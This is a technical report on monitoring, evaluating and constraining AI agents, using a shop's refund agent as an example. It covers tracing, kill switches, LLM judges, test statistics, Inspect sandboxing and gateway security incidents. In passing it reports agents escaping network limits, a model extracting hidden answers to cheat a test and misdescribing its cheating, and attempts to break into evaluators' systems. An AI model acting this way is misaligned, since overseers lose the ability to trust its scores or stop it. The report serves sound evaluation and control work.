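Separate storage also lets the team control access to each store. An engineer who wants to know why replies are slow can see the timings without seeing customers' messages. The agent itself should have access to neither store, since it could otherwise read other customers' messages or delete the evidence of its own mistakes.

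### Why recording happens beside the action

Tracing software usually collects finished spans and sends them in batches to a separate server while the agent keeps working. If that server goes down for ten minutes, the shop loses ten minutes of records, but its customers still get their refunds. Hedron's *Security audit sink*, the documentation of a web framework's security log, states that a failure in the log must never break the handling of a request. In *VERONICA-core*, a failure in OpenTelemetry doesn't affect the spending and step limits, because they follow a separate path.

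Recording done this way fails open, meaning the action goes ahead even if the recording breaks down. A permission check that breaks down should normally fail closed and refuse the action.

The same design makes tracing unsuitable for blocking actions. The span for a refund is complete only once the refund has run, so the money has gone before the tracing server receives the span. To block the refund, the server would have to sit between the agent and the payment company, and then every outage of the server would halt the shop's refunds.

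A few actions may be too important to take without a record. For those, the shop could have its gateway write the record first and refuse the action if that fails. *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), a draft standard for logging the requests that AI systems refuse, similarly requires the system to log each request before any safety check begins.

### What a delay costs

If harm continues at a steady rate, the total loss is that rate times the time until someone stops it. For example, if a badly worded prompt change makes the shop's agent grant a wrong $180 refund every two minutes, the shop loses $90 a minute.

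| What stops it | Time until it stops | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A permission check with the right rule | Before the first refund | $0 |
| An automatic stop after an alert | 2 minutes | $180 |
| A person who answers an alert | 20 minutes | $1,800 |
| Someone who reads the traces the next morning | 10 hours | $54,000 |

The calculation doesn't apply to harm that happens all at once. When an agent deletes a database, the damage is complete within seconds, so an alert after one minute saves no more data than one after an hour.

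Red Hat describes a steady fault in which an agent's request to open a support ticket succeeded, but the response timed out. The agent kept retrying and opened 43 duplicate tickets overnight. The pattern would have been easy to see in a trace, but nobody was watching. Red Hat suggests that it should have set off an alert after the third attempt. Stopping the agent immediately then would have prevented 40 of the 43 duplicates.

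### Alerts that stop a run

Software can stop a run as soon as an alert goes off, without waiting for a person, but the alert depends on a record of something the agent has already done. According to Elastic's *What is LLM observability?*, automated alerts allow a response "before end users are impacted". That is realistic for problems that build up, such as replies that get slower all afternoon, but not for a wrong refund.

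Such alerts also make it possible to judge a whole run, including steps that look harmless individually. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows the full sequence of a model's actions and checks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

Most of the delay in stopping an agent can come after the alert. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around its network limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento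 con sus modelos* adds that there was confusion over whether to stop it.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop any research job that uses its models. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job gets an identifier and attaches it to every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run, and refuses the request if it doesn't. A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because permissions are stored temporarily. If Control Room is unavailable, every request fails.

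Control Room is therefore an enforcement point, and the monitor only supplies grounds for using it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out two limits. The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automated system has decided to stop the job. The job's own program may also keep running without further output from the model. If an agent had already started a script that issues refunds, cutting off the model wouldn't stop the script.

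Deciding whether to stop an agent can take far longer than stopping it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports an OpenAI rule that gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, after which the process halts if they haven't. If the alert takes 15 minutes, the decision 30 minutes and the stop 35 seconds, harm could continue for about 46 minutes even if everything works. At the shop's $90 a minute, that comes to about $4,100. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation of the jobs it covers.

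An alert that triggers a stop is still well worth having for harm that nobody has written a rule for.

### Text or hashes

Anyone debugging a wrong answer needs the text that led to it. The shop could explain the late refund only because its trace included the purchase date and the returns policy. Both were in tool results, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

Privacy and security are reasons to record less, because the log becomes a second copy of everything customers typed. *Why Logging AI Prompts Creates Compliance Risk*, by Data443, which sells controls for AI agents, warns that a readable log collects social security numbers, patient identifiers and card data in a system not designed to hold them. It recommends logging a hash instead of the prompt.

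A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the hash. If the 43 ticket requests had identical text, their matching hashes would reveal the loop without showing what the tickets said. But changing a single character changes the whole hash, so hashes can't show that two differently worded complaints are about the same fault. A hash of the returns policy also can't show that the limit was 30 days.

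Hashes also don't hide short texts well, because an attacker can hash every possible text and look for a match. Suppose an attacker has the hash of a 16-digit card number and knows its first six digits, which identify the issuer, and its last four, which often appear on receipts. That leaves six unknown digits, or a million combinations. The last digit of the card number is a checksum of the others, which rules out nine-tenths of the combinations, and a laptop can try the remaining 100,000 in well under a second.

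A secret key in the calculation prevents this unless the attacker has the key. Cisco's *Redaction* describes a simpler precaution in DefenseClaw, a security tool that inspects prompts and tool calls. The tool replaces sensitive text in its logs with the text's length and a short hash, but omits the hash for short values.

How much text a tool needs to record depends on its job. Whenever veronica-core halts or degrades a call, its audit log records the time, the rule, the decision and the place in the run. That is enough to explain why a budget blocked the call, whatever the prompt was. *SCITT-Refusal-Events* requires a hash of the prompt and forbids storing the original. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that the system received a particular prompt only if someone else supplies that prompt. Neither record contains the text an engineer would need to find out why a reply was wrong.

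A team that needs the text can mask the most sensitive parts before storing it. The shop's guardrail masks card numbers, but that doesn't help if the tracing software copies the message before the guardrail reads it. OpenTelemetry lets a developer add a function that edits the text before the tracing software records it. The same function can upload the text to separate storage. It is supposed to run for every call, even when sampling drops the trace, so a team that keeps 1% of its traces could still be storing all of its customers' messages there.

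Model providers face the same conflict on a larger scale. OpenAI offers some business customers "zero data retention", under which it keeps neither prompts nor replies once it has processed a request. It now says that the safety checks that work under this arrangement judge each interaction separately, but that some serious risks may become visible only across several. It is previewing a system that would look for patterns across related interactions without letting its staff read them. The text would stay on the customer's machines or, in an option still in development, on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

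## Output evaluation: scoring what the system produces

The trace of the late refund doesn't mark the run as wrong. Output evaluation compares many such runs with the returns policy and computes a score, such as the share of refunds that followed the policy.

### Before release

An evaluation before release needs a fixed test set, a scoring rule for each case and a pass mark. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple cases taken from real failures instead of waiting for hundreds. The shop's first case could be a customer who asks for a refund on the grinder on day 41. The agent passes if it declines politely and the payment system shows no refund. The set also needs customers who ask on day 12 and should get their money, because an agent that refused everybody would pass a set made up only of late requests.

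Each case should come with a reference solution, a known good result that passes the scoring rule. This helps expose faults in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the scoring code rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

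The pass mark depends on what the cases are for. An agent should pass nearly 100% of the cases that earlier versions could handle, but it can start with a low score on new and difficult tasks. The shop might require a pass on every case about the customer's identity and on 90% of the rest.

Scores from two versions of a system are comparable only if the same scoring code produced both. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that correcting the scoring of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A team that corrects a scoring rule should therefore also rescore the old version's stored runs with the corrected rule.

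### On live traffic

A test set can't cover everything that changes after release, such as a new model version or a tool that starts returning data in a different format. Red Hat describes an incident in which an agent told a customer the company accepted returns for 90 days, when the limit was 30. The customer sent back a $280 product on day 47, and the company had to honour the agent's promise. Red Hat argues that an LLM judge with access to the policy would have given this reply a low score.

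Live runs have no answer key, so the judge has to work from the policy and the trace. The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the shop scores 100 conversations a night, and the share of wrong answers rises from 2% to 5%. The team would expect five wrong answers a night instead of two, but even at the old rate, about one night in 20 would have five or more. Over a week, the expected number rises from 14 to 35, and a count of 35 would be very unlikely at the old rate.

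### Code, people and LLM judges

Ordinary code is the best scorer when the score depends on a fact it can check, such as whether the payment system lists a refund. It is fast, cheap to run, and always gives the same result for the same input. But it rejects correct answers in a form that nobody anticipated, as happened on CORE-Bench, and it can't score tone.

People can score tone, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), experts who assessed suggested improvements to software reached an average kappa of 0.724 with each other. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

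κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the answers are good. If 90% of the shop's replies are good, a judge that approves every reply agrees with a human reviewer 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so the judge's kappa is 0.

An LLM judge receives the question, the answer and the criteria in a prompt, and ends its reply with a grade in a fixed format so that code can extract it. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" instead of guessing. A team should also have people score some of the same cases, because LLM judges vary a lot.

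### How well judges agree with people

A good judge with a clear rule can agree with people almost as often as they agree with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people each decided whether 30 replies broke a given rule. The judge agreed with them in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90 (kappa 0.76). With so few comparisons, each percentage is uncertain by at least 5 points, so the study doesn't show whether people agree more with the judge or with each other.

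In the software study, GPT-5.4 was a much more lenient judge, giving a favourable verdict in 43% of the cases that people judged unfavourably. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgements raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48, still well below the experts' 0.724.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements. In MT-Bench, the judge chooses the better of two chatbot replies, and the researchers compared its choices with human experts' choices. In JudgeBench, one of the two answers is objectively correct. The table shows seven of the judges. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the reply shown first is from one half when the judge compares each pair in both orders.

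| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias | Price per million input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 | $5.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 | $0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.004 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 | $2.50 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.037 | $0.15 |
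| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 | $0.20 |

Llama 3.3 70B was the fifth-best of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but one of the worst on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts which reply people prefer may therefore be poor at detecting which reply is wrong, and the shop needs a judge that can detect wrong replies to check refunds.

The kappas on MT-Bench are much lower than the raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% raw agreement with the experts but a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it, because with two possible verdicts and 50% chance agreement, 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that the experts rated as equal, which the 84.9% excludes but kappa apparently includes.

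As a judge, Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992, yet it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Running a biased judge again only reproduces the bias, so a team should swap the order of the replies and count a win only if the same reply wins both times. Bias towards longer replies, a well-known problem in 2023, was close to zero in all 21 judges. The tests ran in March and April 2026 with the models' reasoning switched off, so newer judges that reason first may do better.

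Scoring one run at a time, as the shop's judge does, avoids position bias, but the scores still depend on which judge is used. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at a setting that allows random variation, while different judges agreed only 76% of the time. A team that replaces its judge should rescore old runs with the new one before comparing versions.

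Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, two judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 evaluations, while pairs of human raters agreed on only 90.5% to 93.2% of a sample of about 1,000. The judges' higher agreement doesn't mean they were more accurate than the human raters.

### How many cases a comparison needs

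Suppose the shop's agent passes 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. The usual 95% interval for a pass rate *p* on *n* cases is *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is about 4 points either way, so the agent's true rate could be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

If the next version passes 88% of another 200 cases, the fall is 2 points, plus or minus 6, so it could easily be chance. The margin is wider than for a single score because both scores are uncertain.

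The table shows how many cases each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90%, using a test that gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions.

| Real fall | Different cases for each version | Same cases for both versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 14,700 | 3,900 |
| 2 points | 3,800 | 1,200 |
| 5 points | 680 | 280 |
| 10 points | 200 | 110 |

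Testing both versions on the same cases helps because most cases give the same result both times, and only the cases whose results change show a difference between the versions. The last column assumes that 2% of cases change from fail to pass, so a 2-point fall in the pass rate means 4% change from pass to fail. If more results changed at random, a team would need more cases.

Running each case several times and averaging the results removes more of the noise. For a 164-question test, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging lowers the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. But repeating a case adds less information than running a new one. If the shop runs 50 cases four times each, and results on the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs provide only about as much information as 80 independent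 ones. The interval is then nearly 7 points either way.

Many published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, an interval reported as ±4 points should be about ±7 to ±10 points.

The usual formula is also unreliable on small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows intervals that shrink to zero width or extend beyond 100% on a test of 15 questions. If the shop's agent passes 20 out of 20 cases, the formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%. Yet an agent that fails 14% of the time would pass all 20 about once in 20 attempts. Twenty cases are enough to catch a gross fault, but a perfect score on them is weak evidence of reliability.

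A lenient judge makes a fall in the share of good replies harder to detect. Suppose the shop's judge approves 95% of good replies but also 43% of bad ones, the error rate of the lenient judge in the software study. When 90% of the replies are good, the judge approves 89.8% of all replies, which is close to the true share. If the true share falls to 80%, the judge approves 84.6%, so the measured fall is only about half the real one. To detect it, the shop would need about 640 different cases for each version instead of 200. The team can correct the average if it knows the judge's two error rates, which is another reason to have people score a sample.

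### The end state and the path

A scorer can check an agent's end state, its path or both. The end state is what the agent leaves behind, such as a processed refund in the payment system. The path is the series of steps that led there.

Anthropic generally prefers to score the end state, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't foresee. A test that requires certain tool calls in a certain order would fail those routes. Scoring the end state can still be too narrow. On a flight-booking case in τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the test counted it as a failure.

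An agent can reach the right end state in an unacceptable way. Suppose an agent refunds a customer the $60 they are owed without verifying their identity. The payment system looks the same as it would after a correct run, but an agent that skips this check could also refund an impostor. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which analysed the logs of 21,730 agent runs, found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card.

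*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score on τ²-bench and found that 48 of them, or 83%, broke at least one procedural rule. That figure overstates how bad many of the runs were. In 11 instances the agent skipped a required calculator tool, and in one example it correctly added $248 and $259 without it. Skipping an identity check is far more serious, but a single count of violations doesn't distinguish between the two.

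The shop can deal with this by checking the end state and adding a few rules about the path that no good run would break, such as "verify identity before any refund". *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) similarly doesn't count a completed task as a success if the agent broke a policy or made unsupported statements on the way. If a path rule is simple enough to score in code, the permission check can usually enforce it too.

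Some agents also pass by exploiting the test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. METR measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

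An end-state check would have counted the cheating as success, so somebody has to read the traces. One objection is that giving this job to an LLM judge only moves the problem to the judge. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) replies that looking for one specific behaviour in a stretch of text is much easier than carrying out a long task. This argument is persuasive for behaviour that the team can name in advance, but less so for behaviour nobody has anticipated.

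Asking the agent about its behaviour is not a good substitute for scoring its output. In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for cheating attempted it at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

### How Inspect contains a test

Evaluating an agent means letting it act, so the test itself needs containment. AISI once mistakenly set an impossible hacking task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. According to AISI's August incident report, quoted by Willison, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 attempts.

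Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, keeps the scorer apart from the agent's workspace. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. If the model asks to run a shell command, the tool's code in Inspect's process passes the command to the sandbox and returns the output. When the run ends, the scorer compares the result with the expected answer. The scorer also runs in Inspect's process, so the agent can't read or edit the scoring code unless it escapes the sandbox or the test's author has copied the code into it.

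The separation is weaker when the scorer has to inspect the sandbox, for example to run a program that the agent wrote, because the agent may have altered the tools that the scorer relies on. Inspect's version of PaperBench, in which agents reproduce research papers, avoids this problem by using two tasks. In UK AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design*, the first task exports the agent's files, and the second unpacks them, runs them and has an LLM judge score the results.

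By default, Inspect's Docker container has no network access. But according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a team's own configuration replaces the default completely, so the container can reach the internet if the team leaves out the line that turns the network off. That line restricts only the container, so a search tool or scorer that runs outside it can still go online.

Inspect can cap each test case by time, messages, model calls, tokens or cost. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* notes that a run that reaches a limit is still scored, nearly always as incorrect. A limit that is too tight therefore makes a slow agent look incapable. One of the time limits excludes time spent waiting, so a busy model provider doesn't lower the score, but AISI advises setting an ordinary time limit as well.

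Inspect also distinguishes wrong answers from answers it couldn't score. In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, one answer is right, one is wrong, the scoring code crashes on a third, and the judge returns an unreadable grade for a fourth. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports 50% accuracy. Counting them as wrong would give 25%. A team should check how many answers were left out, particularly if the judge tends to fail on long or confused ones, since those may also be the worst.

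### When a score becomes a filter

A score normally describes a system's performance over many cases. If the shop instead runs the same judge on each reply before sending it, and holds back any reply that scores below a cut-off, the judge becomes a content guardrail. Red Hat describes using a low score to send a reply to a person for review before the customer sees it. Dreadnode, which makes tools for testing AI systems, lets developers attach a threshold to a scorer and use that scorer in an agent's hooks, which are pieces of code that run at set points in the agent's loop.

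The conditions have to change, but very little of the code does. The table assumes 2,000 replies a day and a judge that reads 4,000 tokens per reply, at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $5 per million input tokens.

| | Nightly evaluation of 100 replies | Guardrail on every reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time allowed | Hours | A second or two, while the customer waits |
| Cost per call | $0.02, or $2 a day | $0.02, or $40 a day |
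| Price of a mistake | A slightly wrong average, which the team can correct | A good reply held back, or a bad one sent |
| If the judge returns no readable grade | Leave the case out | Send the reply or hold it back |

The agent's own run cost about three cents, so a two-cent judge on every reply raises the cost of a conversation by about 60%. GPT-oss 120B as the judge would cost less than a tenth of a cent per reply, but the shop would first have to test whether it is good enough.

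The lenient judge's mistakes matter much more when it filters replies than when it estimates average quality. On a day when 1,800 of the 2,000 replies are good, it approves 1,796, so its average is almost exactly right. As a filter, it would hold back 90 good replies and send 86 bad ones. These errors nearly cancel in the average, but each one affects a different customer. Before using a judge as a filter, a team therefore has to measure its recall and false positive rate and use both to choose the cut-off, as for any other guardrail.

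A filter also has less information than the nightly judge because it runs before the refund. It can only read the proposal, while the judge can check whether the payment system recorded the refund. The proposal would have been enough in the grinder case, since the model's input already included the purchase date and the policy. The shop would still need the nightly check to catch a promised refund that later fails in the payment system.

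## One tool or several: the arguments on each side

The shop can use almost the same judge to score replies overnight and to hold back bad ones before customers see them. Vendors of combined products base much of their case on overlaps like this. They argue that if two jobs need the same records, rules and models, one product may as well do both. veronica-core's developer disagreed in the library's February 2026 documentation, claiming that a component attempting all four jobs "solves none of them well".

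Nearly everyone in this dispute has a product to promote. Datadog and Cisco's monitoring company, Splunk, already store their customers' records, so it is natural for them to also sell a filter that uses those records. veronica-core is free, but its developer also benefits if people believe a narrow tool is the better design.

### The case for one tool

Suppose the shop's agent looks up a group of orders, saves the customers' addresses to a file and emails the file to an outside company. Staff sometimes ask for each of these actions separately, so a check that examines one action at a time would probably pass all three. David Mytton, whose company Arcjet sells security controls for agents, says in Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* that a risky outcome can develop through "steps that look perfectly reasonable on their own". Arcjet's product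 links an agent's actions across sessions so that a team can write policies about the sequence.

Datadog makes the same argument for AI Guard, its filter for agents. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), AI Guard combines traces with a search for unusual behaviour to block attacks missed by checks of single prompts and replies. A Datadog executive quoted by SecurityBrief US says attackers now hide instructions that can be detected only "across multiple steps". The product's documentation, *AI Guard*, says the filter evaluates the whole conversation, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

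Neither company says how many more attacks this catches, but the reasoning is sound, since a filter that receives only the latest message can't detect a pattern spread over ten. However, another company's software can supply the earlier steps, and Arcjet itself accepts records from any system that uses OpenTelemetry. Timing is a bigger obstacle than combining software from different companies, because traces usually arrive in batches, perhaps after the email has been sent. A filter that has to decide before then must receive each step directly, and a combined product already has that connection.

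Keeping everything in one record also helps investigators. Datadog shows each AI Guard verdict as a span in the trace, with the type of attack detected. An engineer looking into a blocked refund can go from the verdict to the conversation and then to the state of the servers at that moment. With separate tools, the engineer has to match the records by time or by a shared identifier. Mola, Guo and Potts report in *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost* that such traces cut their investigations from days to minutes. They work for Datadog and don't say how many investigations they compared, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

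The same team gives an example of evaluation improving a live filter. AI Guard had flagged a harmless request for help with mathematics. The trace showed that the classifier had mistaken Python code in the model's explanation for a code injection attempt. The engineers adjusted the classifier, and a test on labelled conversations showed that recall had not fallen. Traces of AI Guard's mistakes in production can go into the test set for the next version.

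Evaluations can also become filters. In *What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, published by Splunk, Bhavsar advises teams to turn their best evaluators into live detectors instead of building new ones. Splunk's products include Luna-2, a family of small models for scoring outputs. In *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, Lin says these models make it affordable to run both evaluations and guardrails continuously, and that the guardrails intercept a prompt or reply in under 200 milliseconds.

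A combined product can shorten the time between detecting a problem and stopping it. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert came quickly but the automatic stop failed. Each handover between two companies' products adds another place where the stop can fail. With Datadog, a security team can tighten a policy without changing or redeploying the agent. But the team has to turn on blocking, because AI Guard only reports unsafe actions by default. Starting that way is sensible, since it reveals false alarms before they affect anyone, but a team that never changes the setting may believe it has containment when it only has observability.

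Finally, one product is less work to install. If each of four tools has to exchange data with every other, a team has six connections to maintain. Mola and colleagues estimate that using Datadog's own tools saved them more than a month of initial development. When the security company Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced that it had bought Portkey, a maker of AI gateways, its product chief, Lee Klarich, criticised separate tools as "a patchwork of 'point products'".

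### Companies that combined the jobs by buying them

Several companies, including Palo Alto Networks, have recently bought tools for jobs they did not do themselves. The table adds deals reported in Verdict's *Coralogix acquires AI observability platform Aporia*, Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*, and CrowdStrike's (2026) announcement of its agreement to buy Fiddler.

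| Buyer | Buyer's main business | Bought | What the purchase adds | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coralogix | Monitoring | Aporia | Content guardrails and monitoring for AI | Announced December 2024 |
| OpenAI | Models and agent platforms | Promptfoo | Evaluation and simulated attacks | Announced March 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Security | Portkey | A gateway | Completed May 2026 |
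| Cisco | Networking, with monitoring through Splunk | Galileo, maker of Luna-2 | Evaluation and content guardrails | Completed 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Security | Fiddler | Observability and evaluation | Agreed November 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Security | Dreadnode | Simulated attacks | Agreed November 2026 |

Security companies had already begun buying firms that make filters for prompts and replies. In September 2025, Check Point announced that it would buy Lakera, and F5 announced that it would buy CalypsoAI.

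The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) gives the reported prices as about $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. Both deals should close by the end of January 2027. CrowdStrike distinguishes Fiddler's job from that of its existing product, Falcon Guardian. It says Falcon Guardian protects agents from attack and misuse, while Fiddler checks that they behaved as intended.

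These deals are good evidence that vendors expect customers to want fewer suppliers, but weaker evidence that combined products work better, because merging the software can take years after an acquisition. In TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability*, Steve Koelpin, a principal AI observability engineer at a Fortune 50 company, asks whether Galileo will become part of the way Splunk's customers already work or "another pane of glass nobody wants to manage". Splunk now sells Galileo as Splunk Agent Observability, but renaming it doesn't show that it fits the way those customers work.

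Buying a product also doesn't settle who in the customer's company is responsible. A consultant told TechTarget that platform teams usually run the monitoring, security teams get involved where there is a clear risk, and nobody is responsible for all of it. If the shop bought one product for all four jobs, it would still have to decide who may raise the $200 refund limit.

### Speed, data and behaviour on failure

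The veronica-core documentation claims that a component combining these jobs "solves none of them well", but gives no evidence. There are better reasons to use narrow tools, which a team can test. One is that the jobs make conflicting demands on the software. Bhavsar recommends turning evaluators into guardrails but says it is a misconception that a team can do so directly, and compares what each job requires.

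| | Evaluation | Content guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it runs | In batches, afterwards | During the request |
| Time allowed | Seconds | 50 to 200 milliseconds |
| Accuracy needed | 90% is often enough | 98% or more |
| Different verdicts on the same input | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Availability | Best effort | Essential |

Bhavsar gives no source for these figures, and the 200-millisecond limit is stricter than actual practice. The best general models that Waibl and colleagues tested took between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds, and Datadog uses an LLM judge in AI Guard. The direction of the comparison is still right. A team that moves an evaluator into the live path unchanged will get a filter that is slow, inaccurate, or both. It can reuse the written criteria and labelled examples much more safely than the model and its settings.

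The conflict over failure is harder to resolve, because a permission check should fail closed and tracing should fail open, and two jobs that share a process can't always fail in different ways. In September, a fault in the record-keeping of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway through which companies send requests to many model providers, took down one customer's gateways (LiteLLM, 2026).

The LiteLLM gateway keeps a record of every failed attempt to reach a model. In August a developer passed these records through a function that masks credentials. But each record linked back to the list of earlier records, and the function copied them all, so the data roughly doubled in size with every retry. At that rate, one kilobyte grows to about 34 gigabytes after 25 retries, and in the incident a single request for memory reached 27 gigabytes. The operating system killed the gateway's processes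 dozens of times over three days, and the customer's users got thousands of errors. The incident also required two earlier faults, a model provider that kept failing and an unreachable database that the gateway relied on.

The damage came from running the two jobs in one process, not from buying them from one company. veronica-core's OpenTelemetry adapter shows that a single library can at least prevent a recording error from affecting its spending decisions. That separation would still fail if a fault used up all the process's memory.

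The jobs also need different data. A gateway needs credentials, which should never appear in a trace. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how credentials leaked from the gateway into traces in March. If a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request along with its verdict, LiteLLM logged all of it, including hidden headers with API keys in plain text. Anyone with access to the traces or spending records could then read the keys. The guardrail and the logging code each worked roughly as intended, but nobody had made sure that the guardrail passed on only what the logging code should store.

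Separate tools can leak in the same way. Braintrust sells tracing and evaluation, and its only connection to LiteLLM is that it records the calls passing through it. According to Braintrust's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials*, its software also put customers' credentials into traces. The corrected version records only the fields on a safe list. That fix would work equally well in a combined product, so neither leak is a strong argument for or against combining the jobs.

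### Why a small enforcer is easier to check

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of these, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Simplicity matters more for security than for other software because a flaw that gives someone unwanted access doesn't show up in normal use. The shop would notice on the first day if its gateway refused every refund, but if the gateway approved refunds for anyone who sent an oddly formed request, the shop might not notice until somebody exploited it. People have to find such flaws by reading the code, and they can read a thousand lines far more carefully than a hundred thousand. Anderson's reference monitor had to be small for the same reason.

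A larger product also changes more often, for reasons unrelated to safety. Companies install gateways such as LiteLLM partly to limit spending, but in July a change to how LiteLLM translated certain requests disabled a discount that providers give for repeated text. Some customers' teams spent two to three times as much per day for the same work. Every request still succeeded, so the only signs were the bill and the record of how often the discount applied.

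LiteLLM publishes unusually frank reports about its faults, and a competitor that publishes none may have just as many faults. A small enforcer can have serious flaws too. *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes a flaw in LiteLLM's code for checking callers' keys that let an attacker submit database commands in place of a key. Even the narrowest gateway would need code to check keys. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* reports that attackers were using the flaw within a day and a half of its publication. Such a flaw is easier to find in a small enforcer, but only if someone reviews the code.

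### What a compromised gateway exposes

LiteLLM (2026) advertises "one control plane" for a company's agents, models and tools. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that LiteLLM's gateway stores the keys for every AI provider the company uses, manages users' permissions, routes prompts and replies, and tracks costs. It also describes two flaws that the security company Check Point found. One let any user, even one with read-only access, take over the gateway. The other let any user redirect requests to an outside server and so collect the providers' keys. LiteLLM has fixed both.

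Attackers also tampered with LiteLLM itself twice in 2026. In March they uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, where the packages stayed for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner used in building LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that researchers later examined a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. A domain's presence in the archive doesn't prove that attackers got into the company's systems.

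The second attack came on October 21. LiteLLM's first account said the attackers had probably taken login tokens from the logs of an internal gateway, but its later analysis, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), found a different cause. In May somebody had published a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform for agents. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. In October an attacker used the key to get into the platform, where a GitHub token gave access to all of LiteLLM's code. The malicious version that followed had about 49,000 downloads in less than two hours.

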